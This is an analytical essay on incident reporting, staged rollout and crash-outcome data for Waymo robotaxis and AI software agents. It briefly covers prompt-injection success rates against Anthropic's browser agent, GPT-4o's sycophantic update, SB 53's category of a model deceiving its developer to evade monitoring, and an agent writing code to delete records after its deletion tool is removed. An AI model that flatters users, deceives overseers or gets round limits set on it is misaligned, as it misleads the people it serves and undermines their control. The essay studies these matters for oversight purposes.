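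Regulators can easily punish a company that files no report. California suspended the testing permits of two small companies, Kaizr and Pegasus Technology Holdings, after they failed to submit disengagement reports. A misleading report is harder to detect, so the state needs ways to check what companies submit. Its 2026 rules require cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and companies to keep that data for three years. The California DMV can demand more information after a credible complaint from the public, and it can suspend a deployment permit over misleading data. The suspension can take effect immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information.

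### Reporting duties for AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models now have reporting duties too, but mainly for catastrophes. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

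Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

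A driverless car's crash must be reported once the damage reaches $1,000. If a software agent deletes a company's customer records, California's SB 53 requires the agent's developer to report it only if the deletion also injures someone or meets another of the law's criteria. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The public can't request the incident reports under California's public records law. The first anonymised summary from the state's Office of Emergency Services is due in 2027.

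The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ operations, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, gives deadlines for a first report:

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
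|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An agent that destroyed a firm's records might count as causing "serious harm to property", depending on how regulators interpret "serious". The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report how many tasks their agents complete, so even a full list of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate.

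Below these thresholds, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic found the intrusions its models had made during security tests by searching old transcripts, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Voluntary disclosures are therefore a poor basis for comparing companies, because the most careful company may appear to have the most incidents, as the cautious firm did with its disengagements.

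Volunteers and researchers also collect incidents in public databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1300* covers Waymo cars that reportedly passed stopped school buses in Texas at least 19 times. The entry is based on three news articles and is dated 4 December 2025, the day Reuters reported on the federal inquiry. The database groups similar incidents under the first one reported, so the 19 alleged violations form one entry. Such databases are useful for finding examples and past mistakes, but the number of entries mostly reflects what journalists noticed, and they rarely notice a software agent's mistake in a private account.

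### A report for software agents

A useful report on agents would cover ordinary failures as well as disasters, and it would include a measure of use. For an agent that pays invoices for many firms, a developer's quarterly report might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Count | Per 100,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made or attempted | 200,000 | – |
| Wrong payment, money lost | 6 | 3 |
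| Wrong payment, money recovered | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong payment, stopped by a person | 300 | 150 |
| Precautionary stop, nothing found wrong | 1,200 | 600 |
| Agent asked for help | 400 | 200 |
| User changed their mind | 100 | 50 |

Sorting failures by severity keeps six losses from being overlooked among hundreds of harmless mistakes. But the developer often can't tell how severe a failure was. For example, its logs show that a payment went out, but only the customer knows whether the money came back. Customers may not want to report a loss if they would have to admit that nobody was checking. Aviation has partly addressed this problem with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run for American pilots since 1976. Pilots can avoid some penalties for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. A similar system for agents would gather more cases, but it couldn't give a reliable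 failure rate because nobody would know how many failures go unreported.

Failures per payment are easy to calculate for an agent that makes payments, but every unit for counting a general-purpose agent's work has a flaw. If a developer redesigns an agent to split each job into twice as many tool calls, and it makes just as many mistakes, its failures per call fall by half. Counting tasks avoids this, but one task may take a minute and another all night. The developer could publish both counts, along with the number of actions that changed something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending an email or deleting a record. It should also report each kind of work separately, because otherwise an agent's average would improve if it did more easy jobs, as a car's would if it drove more on empty freeways.

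Reports should sort interventions by cause, because a raw total would repeat the mistake of the disengagement reports. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* lists four types for cars that can serve as a starting point: interventions that prevented a real safety problem, precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, faults the software detected itself, and takeovers because the car was holding up traffic. Reports on software agents need another category for interventions made because the user changed their mind.

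The developer should also publish the precautionary stops so that others can check whether it has hidden failures among them, but nobody should use these stops to rank products. Suppose an outside auditor draws 100 of the 1,200 precautionary stops at random and finds that five prevented a wrong payment. That suggests about 60 mislabelled failures, on top of the 300 the developer reported. With such a small sample, the true number of mislabelled failures could be anywhere from about 20 to 135, so the auditor would want to examine more stops.

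The causes of interventions are hard to judge, even for an honest auditor. A user who stops an agent rarely explains why, and the log may not show what the agent would have done next. Two reviewers could label the same cases separately and publish how often they disagreed. Reviewers will also miss failures that nobody noticed at the time, so the auditor should examine a sample of payments that went through without intervention.

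The auditor has to see real logs, which contain customers' emails, bank details and trade secrets. Customers could agree to this in their contracts, and the auditor could work on the developer's systems without taking copies. Working there protects privacy, but it lets the developer influence what the auditor sees, which was the problem with Cruise's video. The auditor should therefore choose the samples and take complaints directly from customers. Some agents run entirely on a customer's machines, using a model that anyone can download. The developer has no logs of these agents, so the customer would have to keep the records and report failures.

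Auditors also struggle to stay independent if the developer chooses and pays them. A regulator could assign auditors instead and collect the fee from the industry. The regulator would need the power to act on the auditors' findings. METR lacks that power, but the California DMV used it to stop Cruise's driverless cars within weeks of the crash. A large customer could similarly use its contract to require audited reports and to return the agent to supervised work if the developer withheld or falsified them.

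## Widening, pausing and withdrawing a release

Reporting failures protects people only if someone then slows, narrows or withdraws the release. Companies that run large websites automated much of this work years ago, and developers of software agents have adopted their methods.

### How ordinary software spreads

Engineers usually give a new version of a website or app to a small share of users first. They call this share the canary, after the birds coal miners took underground to detect poisonous air. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running online services, lists three requirements: a way to send the change to only some users, a test of whether it is good, and a release process that uses the result. Users who still have the old version serve as a control group. If the canary group gets noticeably more errors, the rollout software can restore the old version without waiting for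 an engineer. Otherwise the share grows in steps until everyone has the change.

According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, the first group typically receives 1% of traffic or less. Engineers look for crashes, jumps in the error rate and slowdowns, which are visible even in a small sample.

A canary release misses rarer faults. Suppose an agent has a million users who each give it ten tasks a day, so a 1% canary handles 100,000 tasks a day. If the old version fails on 0.5% of tasks, the canary group would have about 500 failures a day even on the old version, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 22.

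| Fault added by the new version | Extra failures on the first day | Would the comparison show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | 100 | Yes, 600 failures is far more than chance would produce |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 10 | No, 510 failures is an ordinary day |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | No, and the fault would take ten days to occur even once on average |

The developer would have to hold the release at 1% for about six weeks to detect the 1-in-10,000 fault with reasonable confidence. Few software companies wait that long. Comparing the new version with the old one also misses faults that both share and harms that take months to appear, such as a wrong figure in a tax return.

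### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, particularly when they expressed negative emotions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* explains that several training changes had combined badly. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal and the earlier protections against flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

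OpenAI says the update generally looked good in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results.

A bigger canary group would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because people tend to like flattery and their approval made the fault look like an improvement. Similarly, an agent that reports every job as finished will get good ratings until somebody checks the work.

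OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised an "alpha" testing phase and said that problems with a model's behaviour would block a launch, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. The power to block a launch is probably the most useful of these changes, because the next fault may be something other than sycophancy that nobody has thought to measure. In this case, the only correct warning was the testers' vague unease.

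### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic began a staged release of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome* reported that Anthropic blocked financial, adult and piracy sites by default and that the agent asked users before taking risky actions such as sharing personal data. Anthropic had earlier tested the agent against 123 prompt injections in a mode that let it act without asking. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them.

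Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product was a good idea without complete protection. Willison praised Anthropic for being more open about the risks than its competitors, but still thought the approach would fail, partly because ordinary users can't be expected to judge those risks.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers. It published results from a different test, in which an automated attacker combined known tricks and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against the new model, Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

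Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the last step in 2026, when every paid plan had access. By then, no attack in the company's original test succeeded against three newer models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. Anthropic dates that test to the pilot but doesn't say whether it used the same 123 cases. The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional testers.

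| Test | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Professional testers' attacks, 2026, Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, using the best safeguards of November 2025 |
| Professional testers' attacks, 2026, Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, using the 2026 safeguards |

The 11.2%, 1.4% and 0% rates each come from a different set of attacks, so they don't show one steady improvement. In November 2025, Opus 4.5's safeguards seemed to limit successful attacks to 1.4%, but about 12 times as many got through in the stronger test. Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning settings and replaced the model that graded the results, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference. Still, the beta's users were probably much less protected against a skilled attacker than the published rate suggested.

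The two bottom rows can be compared because they use the same attacks. The newer model resisted far more of them by itself, and the newer safeguards stopped the rest. Another model, Claude Fable 5, let through 0.3%, all in what Anthropic calls low-severity scenarios. If a million users' agents met 1,000 injections a day in total, as assumed earlier, about three a day would succeed at that rate.

The pilot's own contribution is less clear. Early users probably helped improve the defences, because Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks that includes some found by monitoring real use. But neither announcement gives the number of attacks users encountered or the number that succeeded. Anthropic could have produced every published figure without releasing the agent. The missing figures would show whether its test attacks resemble real ones, which is the main thing a pilot can add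 to a laboratory test.

General availability also came with less human supervision. By default, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, but users can switch back to manual approval. The change partly answers Willison's doubts about users, since the classifier did much better than people in Anthropic's study of coding agents. It doesn't answer the objection about incomplete protection, and Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target". A developer that widens access and reduces supervision at the same time will find it harder to tell which change caused a later rise in incidents.

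### The school bus recall

Waymo's school bus problem began with a routine software update, which most of its cars received in mid-September 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation to the federal regulator. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. The update changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, so the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The car would then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

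In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, past children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about it. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that earlier cases were likely.

Waymo's engineers had also noticed that more of its cars were passing buses, and they found the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last from 14 November.

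A small first stage would have had little chance of catching this. There were twelve citations over about 14 million miles, or roughly one every 1.2 million miles. A release to 1% of the fleet would have covered about 20,000 miles a week and taken more than a year to produce one citation. There were surely more violations than citations, but the fault was still far too rare to detect by comparing the new release with the old one, as websites do. Testing the changed software against a library of school bus scenarios would have been much quicker, provided the library included a car that had already stopped.

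Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and on 10 December the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated. A recall of this kind is a formal admission of a defect and doesn't necessarily take cars off the road.

By then there were signs that the fix wasn't enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin school district told the agency about five more incidents in November, after the update. The district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined because it believed the updated cars handled buses better than human drivers did. More incidents followed in January, including the one on 12 January in which a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving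 Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) puts Austin's total for the school year at 20.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix. It is asking whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The article also notes that a query isn't a finding against the company and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

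### Why "most came after the fix" proves little

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell, provided the later period was longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten buses a week during the nine weeks between the faulty update and the fix, and 2.5 a week during the next 40 school weeks. That makes 90 incidents before the fix and 100 after it, although the weekly rate fell by 75%. The fleet also grew, which would add incidents even if each car drove better.

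The later incidents may also have other causes. Waymo's fix stopped cars from prioritizing a clear road for the bus over staying stopped, but it couldn't have prevented a remote worker from answering "No". A company can repair one fault while another still exposes the public to the same danger, so the recall has to be judged by whether cars still pass buses.

Waymo's reply is also weak evidence, because a citation requires a camera or police officer to record the violation and someone to issue the ticket, and schools close for much of the summer. A better measure would be how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered each month and what share they passed illegally. Waymo could probably calculate this, because its monitoring found the first case in September 2025 without a citation. An outside reviewer could check a sample of the recordings.

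### The fault that came back on the freeway

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on freeways around Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

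Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another Waymo appeared to try to pass highway police who were slowing traffic. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, six days before the public announcement, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities.

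Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other was for junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

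### Narrowing a release instead of ending it

The freeway ban is one of the partial restrictions the California DMV can impose, along with limits on fleet size, speed and the weather in which cars may drive. Waymo kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. In 2023, by contrast, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely.

A regulator that can only shut a service down may hesitate to do so over a fault that affects a small part of the driving. The power to restrict part of the service makes it easier to act early. Companies also impose partial restrictions voluntarily. After Waymo's cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company in April 2026 tightened the limits on the weather they could drive in while it developed a permanent fix.

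Suppose a coding agent has deleted live databases at several companies. Its developer could respond in the same way without withdrawing the agent:

| Limit for robotaxis | A comparable limit for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Fleet size | Only a tenth of customers may let it change live systems |
| Place | It may work on test copies of databases but not on live ones |
| Speed | It may delete at most ten records before a person checks |
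| Weather | It may not change anything during an outage or while a backup is overdue |

Customers could still use the agent to write and test code. But the limits are harder to enforce than a freeway ban, because an agent may get the same result another way. If the developer removes the agent's tool for deleting records, the agent can write a short program that deletes them. The agent should therefore have a database account without permission to delete records, so that the database refuses the deletion. Usually only the customer can set up such an account.

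No agency in the United States has the range of options for software agents that California has for self-driving cars. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 cut off harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A regulator able to impose narrower restrictions could have disabled a particular ability or blocked a particular group of users, but it would have needed to know a lot about how the products worked.

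### What a withdrawal can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch every user back to the previous version within hours, if that version is still available. Switching back also restores any faults the update had fixed. Waymo instead repaired the school bus fault with a new version, and the faulty software stayed on the road for weeks while the company wrote and installed the replacement.

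| What the company released | How quickly it can act | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model or agent | Hours | Emails sent, data copied, money paid out |
| Robotaxi software | A day to restrict driving, but about two weeks to install each of Waymo's two fixes | Crashes and injuries |
| Model that anyone can download | It can't recall existing copies | Every copy, and any harm people do with it |

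A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because people can keep running their copies. The developer can release a safer version and ask them to switch, but someone who wants the unsafe behaviour will ignore the request. Publishing the weights should therefore be the last stage and have the strictest release gate. Before then, the developer can offer the same model for several months as a hosted service, which it can still withdraw.

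A developer that withdraws a hosted agent also needs records of what the faulty version did and for which customers, so that it can warn them. Otherwise, even after a fast rollback, customers may not know they need to change a password or cancel a payment.

### Proving that a fix worked

Gradual rollout and automatic rollback already work well for software agents when developers use them for frequent and obvious faults. Partial restrictions would be worth adding. Waymo's recalls also suggest a stricter rule that, after a serious failure, the release should stay narrow until somebody other than the developer has confirmed the fix.

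California now applies this rule to Waymo's freeway driving. The ban remains until the company shows the department that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). In June, by contrast, Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began updating its cars, and the failures returned.

Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 11 days of normal freeway service without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 110 days to show that it had fallen by 90%. The real numbers would be higher, because the three cars on 9 November entered the same construction zone and weren't independent failures. KQED reports that the ban covers testing as well as passenger service, so for now the evidence has to come from closed courses, simulations or freeways in other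 states.

An agent's developer can collect this evidence faster and without endangering anyone. Suppose the accounting firm's agent has paid a forged invoice and the developer announces a fix. The firm first goes back to approving every payment. It then replays the forgery on a copy of its books. This test is necessary but proves little, because the developer has probably trained the new version on that invoice.

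An outside tester should next write 300 new forgeries and keep them from the developer. If the agent pays none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% for forgeries like those, provided they aren't all variations on a few tricks. The tester should include cases that cause the same loss in another way, such as a genuine supplier's invoice that arrives twice. The fix may also have made the agent reject genuine invoices, so the tester should check that it still pays a batch of ordinary ones.

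If the agent passes, the firm can let it make small payments without approval and keep checking a random sample of them. The firm raises the limit only after enough payments to show that the failure rate is acceptable. If the same kind of loss happens again, the firm shouldn't accept another fix based only on the developer's assurance, and the developer should tell every customer who received the first fix that the loss happened again.

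## What the outcome data show

A successful fix removes one fault, but it doesn't show whether a product released in stages hurts fewer people overall. The best data on that question come from robotaxis, and nearly all of the data are from Waymo.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are derived from the differences and percentages it publishes.

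| Crashes in which | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone dies or is seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| an airbag deploys in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| anyone reports an injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The figures include all crashes, whoever was at fault. Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 15 of these, while human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, of which Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

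### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

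By one federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo next raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for them. It makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Finally, Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, which can change the results a lot. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet has 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 57% below the human average and 75% below the adjusted benchmark.

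Waymo can't adjust its human crash benchmark for the time of day because its estimates of human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than humans do, the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage. Weather may bias the comparison in the robotaxis' favor, since a company that suspends service during a flood avoids crashes that human drivers still have.

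The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for judging whether Waymo improves on today's traffic, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would need to compare Waymo with sober drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison.

### Who checked the numbers

Waymo's staff did most of this research. Two of their peer-reviewed papers compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second paper, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and reported results for eleven types of crash. Reviewers can check the method, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculations, but reviewers can't count the crashes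 themselves.

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by raising the human count. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis by the insurers' institute IIHS, instead removes robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver probably wouldn't have reported. The researchers took federal reports from 2021 to 2024, dropped duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough to keep. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles.

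Electrek gives the resulting crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. The researchers may have misjudged whether people would report some crashes, but Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes, more than three times as many as it had, to match the human rate. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%.

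The results for individual cities agree less well:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result from IIHS means little because the sample is so small. Collision Repair Mag reports that it rests on about 555,000 Waymo miles, in which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes at the overall rate. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. The two columns measure different things over different years, and IIHS includes crashes that only damage property, so Waymo's cars in San Francisco may be much better at preventing injuries than at preventing property damage.

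IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Other companies don't volunteer national figures for their driverless mileage, so the institute couldn't calculate their crash rates. Its president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale ...".

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage. It draws on reports from every company that files them. If Waymo had overstated its mileage, all its crash rates would look too low by the same proportion, but the mix would stay the same. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with Waymo's. This supports the claim that driverless cars do particularly well at junctions, though the mix of crash types can't show how often they crash.

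### What the insurance studies add

Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police reports. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims that other people made against Waymo and against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

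A later study of 25 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the study compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's advantage therefore can't come mainly from newer vehicles with better brakes and airbags.

Insurance claims indicate fault better than crash counts do, because people normally claim against whoever they think caused the damage. But Waymo helped produce both studies, so they are more useful as a second kind of data than as an independent assessment. Quartz, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more evaluations done without the company.

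### Objections to the crash record

Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, which could exaggerate Waymo's advantage. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, which could lower their injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts anyone hurt in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%, so empty trips probably explain little of the drop in injury crashes.

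The published comparison uses human rates for surface streets because Waymo has driven few freeway miles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all of Waymo, have prepared separate benchmarks for surface streets and freeways. Until Waymo publishes results against the freeway benchmark, its good record on city streets does not address California's concern about its cars entering closed freeway lanes.

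Yoshida and Koopman raise a more fundamental objection in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, which is that major software changes tend to invalidate earlier miles as evidence. Waymo answers that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total. It also points out that studies of automatic braking often combine several manufacturers' systems.

Safety could still have declined recently without much effect on the cumulative total. In an update covering miles driven through March, Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected, also an 82% reduction. Subtracting those results from the June totals leaves 134 fewer crashes in the latest quarter, out of roughly 160 expected. That is a reduction of 80% to 85%, allowing for rounding, so the newer software seems to have done about as well as the old. But this covers only three months, and Waymo's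 cars had more than one fault that could never be detected from this number of injuries.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful one. At the national rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 20% chance of one death or none over that distance, so even a count that low wouldn't be enough to show that Waymo's cars are safer. The national rate is also only a rough guide to the death rate on city streets.

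Serious injuries give better evidence, although the number of crashes, three, is small here too. The true average over that distance could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark of 58 is right, the reduction in crashes that kill or seriously injure someone is therefore between 85% and 99%.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations show that the software can avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that people usually cause, but they can't include a new kind of fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

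### Harms outside the crash data

A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, according to The Verge Today (2026), which notes that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. A death caused by an ambulance's late arrival doesn't count as a crash, and neither does illegally passing a school bus, unless the car hits something. Yoshida and Koopman also cite incidents involving red lights, flooded roads and light-rail tracks, and argue that the public expects careful driving as well as a low crash rate.

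Waymo points out that its data include any collision with one of its cars that has stopped in the road. That is a fair reply about collisions, but it doesn't address the delay when a stopped car blocks an ambulance.

The harm from robotaxis delaying ambulances doesn't cancel out the reduction in injuries. Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, and it would take a great many delays to outweigh that. Human drivers also block ambulances, and nobody can say whether robotaxis are worse without knowing how often human drivers do it. Cities could measure the minutes of delay each kind of vehicle causes per million miles, probably getting much of the data from dispatch records and cameras on fire engines.

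### Whether staging made the difference

I think the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers is strong. That evidence does not prove that staged release is the reason, because there is no comparable company, with the same engineers and sensors, that opened in several cities at once.

Staging could have helped by exposing faults while few cars were on the road, or by giving managers chances to decide against expanding. But Waymo also had expensive sensors, years of funding and remote staff, which could have produced a similar crash rate with fewer stages, or with stages that revealed no problems.

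Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of staged release. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California's data to compare Cruise's and Waymo's early driverless cars in San Francisco, and Cruise's had more crashes per million miles. Both companies went through California's permit stages, so the difference reflects at most how they used those stages. They also had different software, vehicles and routes. The samples were small, with about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

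Cruise's record shows that staged release alone isn't enough. Tesla hasn't published the data needed for a similar comparison, which might have shown a sharper contrast because the company gave little public explanation for removing its safety monitors. Companies with poor records have less reason to publish their mileage, so the available crash rates may come from the companies with the best records.

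Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving incidents in the US fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage grew about 3.3 times. A successful staged release would produce this pattern, but some of the drop may reflect reduced reporting, because the federal government stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025. The estimate also relies on partly extrapolated mileage.

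*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked at California from December 2020 to November 2024. It suggests that incidents rose because companies drove more miles, and it found no sign that each mile became more dangerous. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the paper divided incidents from several places by mileage from California alone.

### Faults found early and late

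A more direct test of a stage is whether it catches faults before more people are exposed to them, and some stages have. Anthropic found prompt injections often worked against its browser agent and added safeguards before releasing it to the first 1,000 customers. Waymo says single events have blocked releases but doesn't describe them.

The best-known faults came to light after the early stages of release. Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers in several cities when they began to pass stopped school buses, and its queue for remote help failed only after the fleet had grown. But a fault that a company fixes during a pilot seldom gets the news coverage of one that strands hundreds of cars, so these examples don't show that early stages rarely work.

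To measure how well a stage catches faults, a company would have to log every serious fault and the stage that found it. If laboratory tests found 200 faults, a pilot found 30 and wide release found five more, the pilot caught 30 of the 35 faults that reached it, or 86%. The five should include only faults that existed during the pilot, not those introduced by later updates. The percentage also doesn't account for severity, and the five missed faults might be the most serious.

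Even this would overstate the pilot's value if a longer laboratory test could have found the same 30 faults without exposing any customers. The log should record whether each fault could have appeared only in real use. Simulation could have caught a car misreading a stop sign, but a queue of impatient customers is hard to simulate well.

### What is known about software agents

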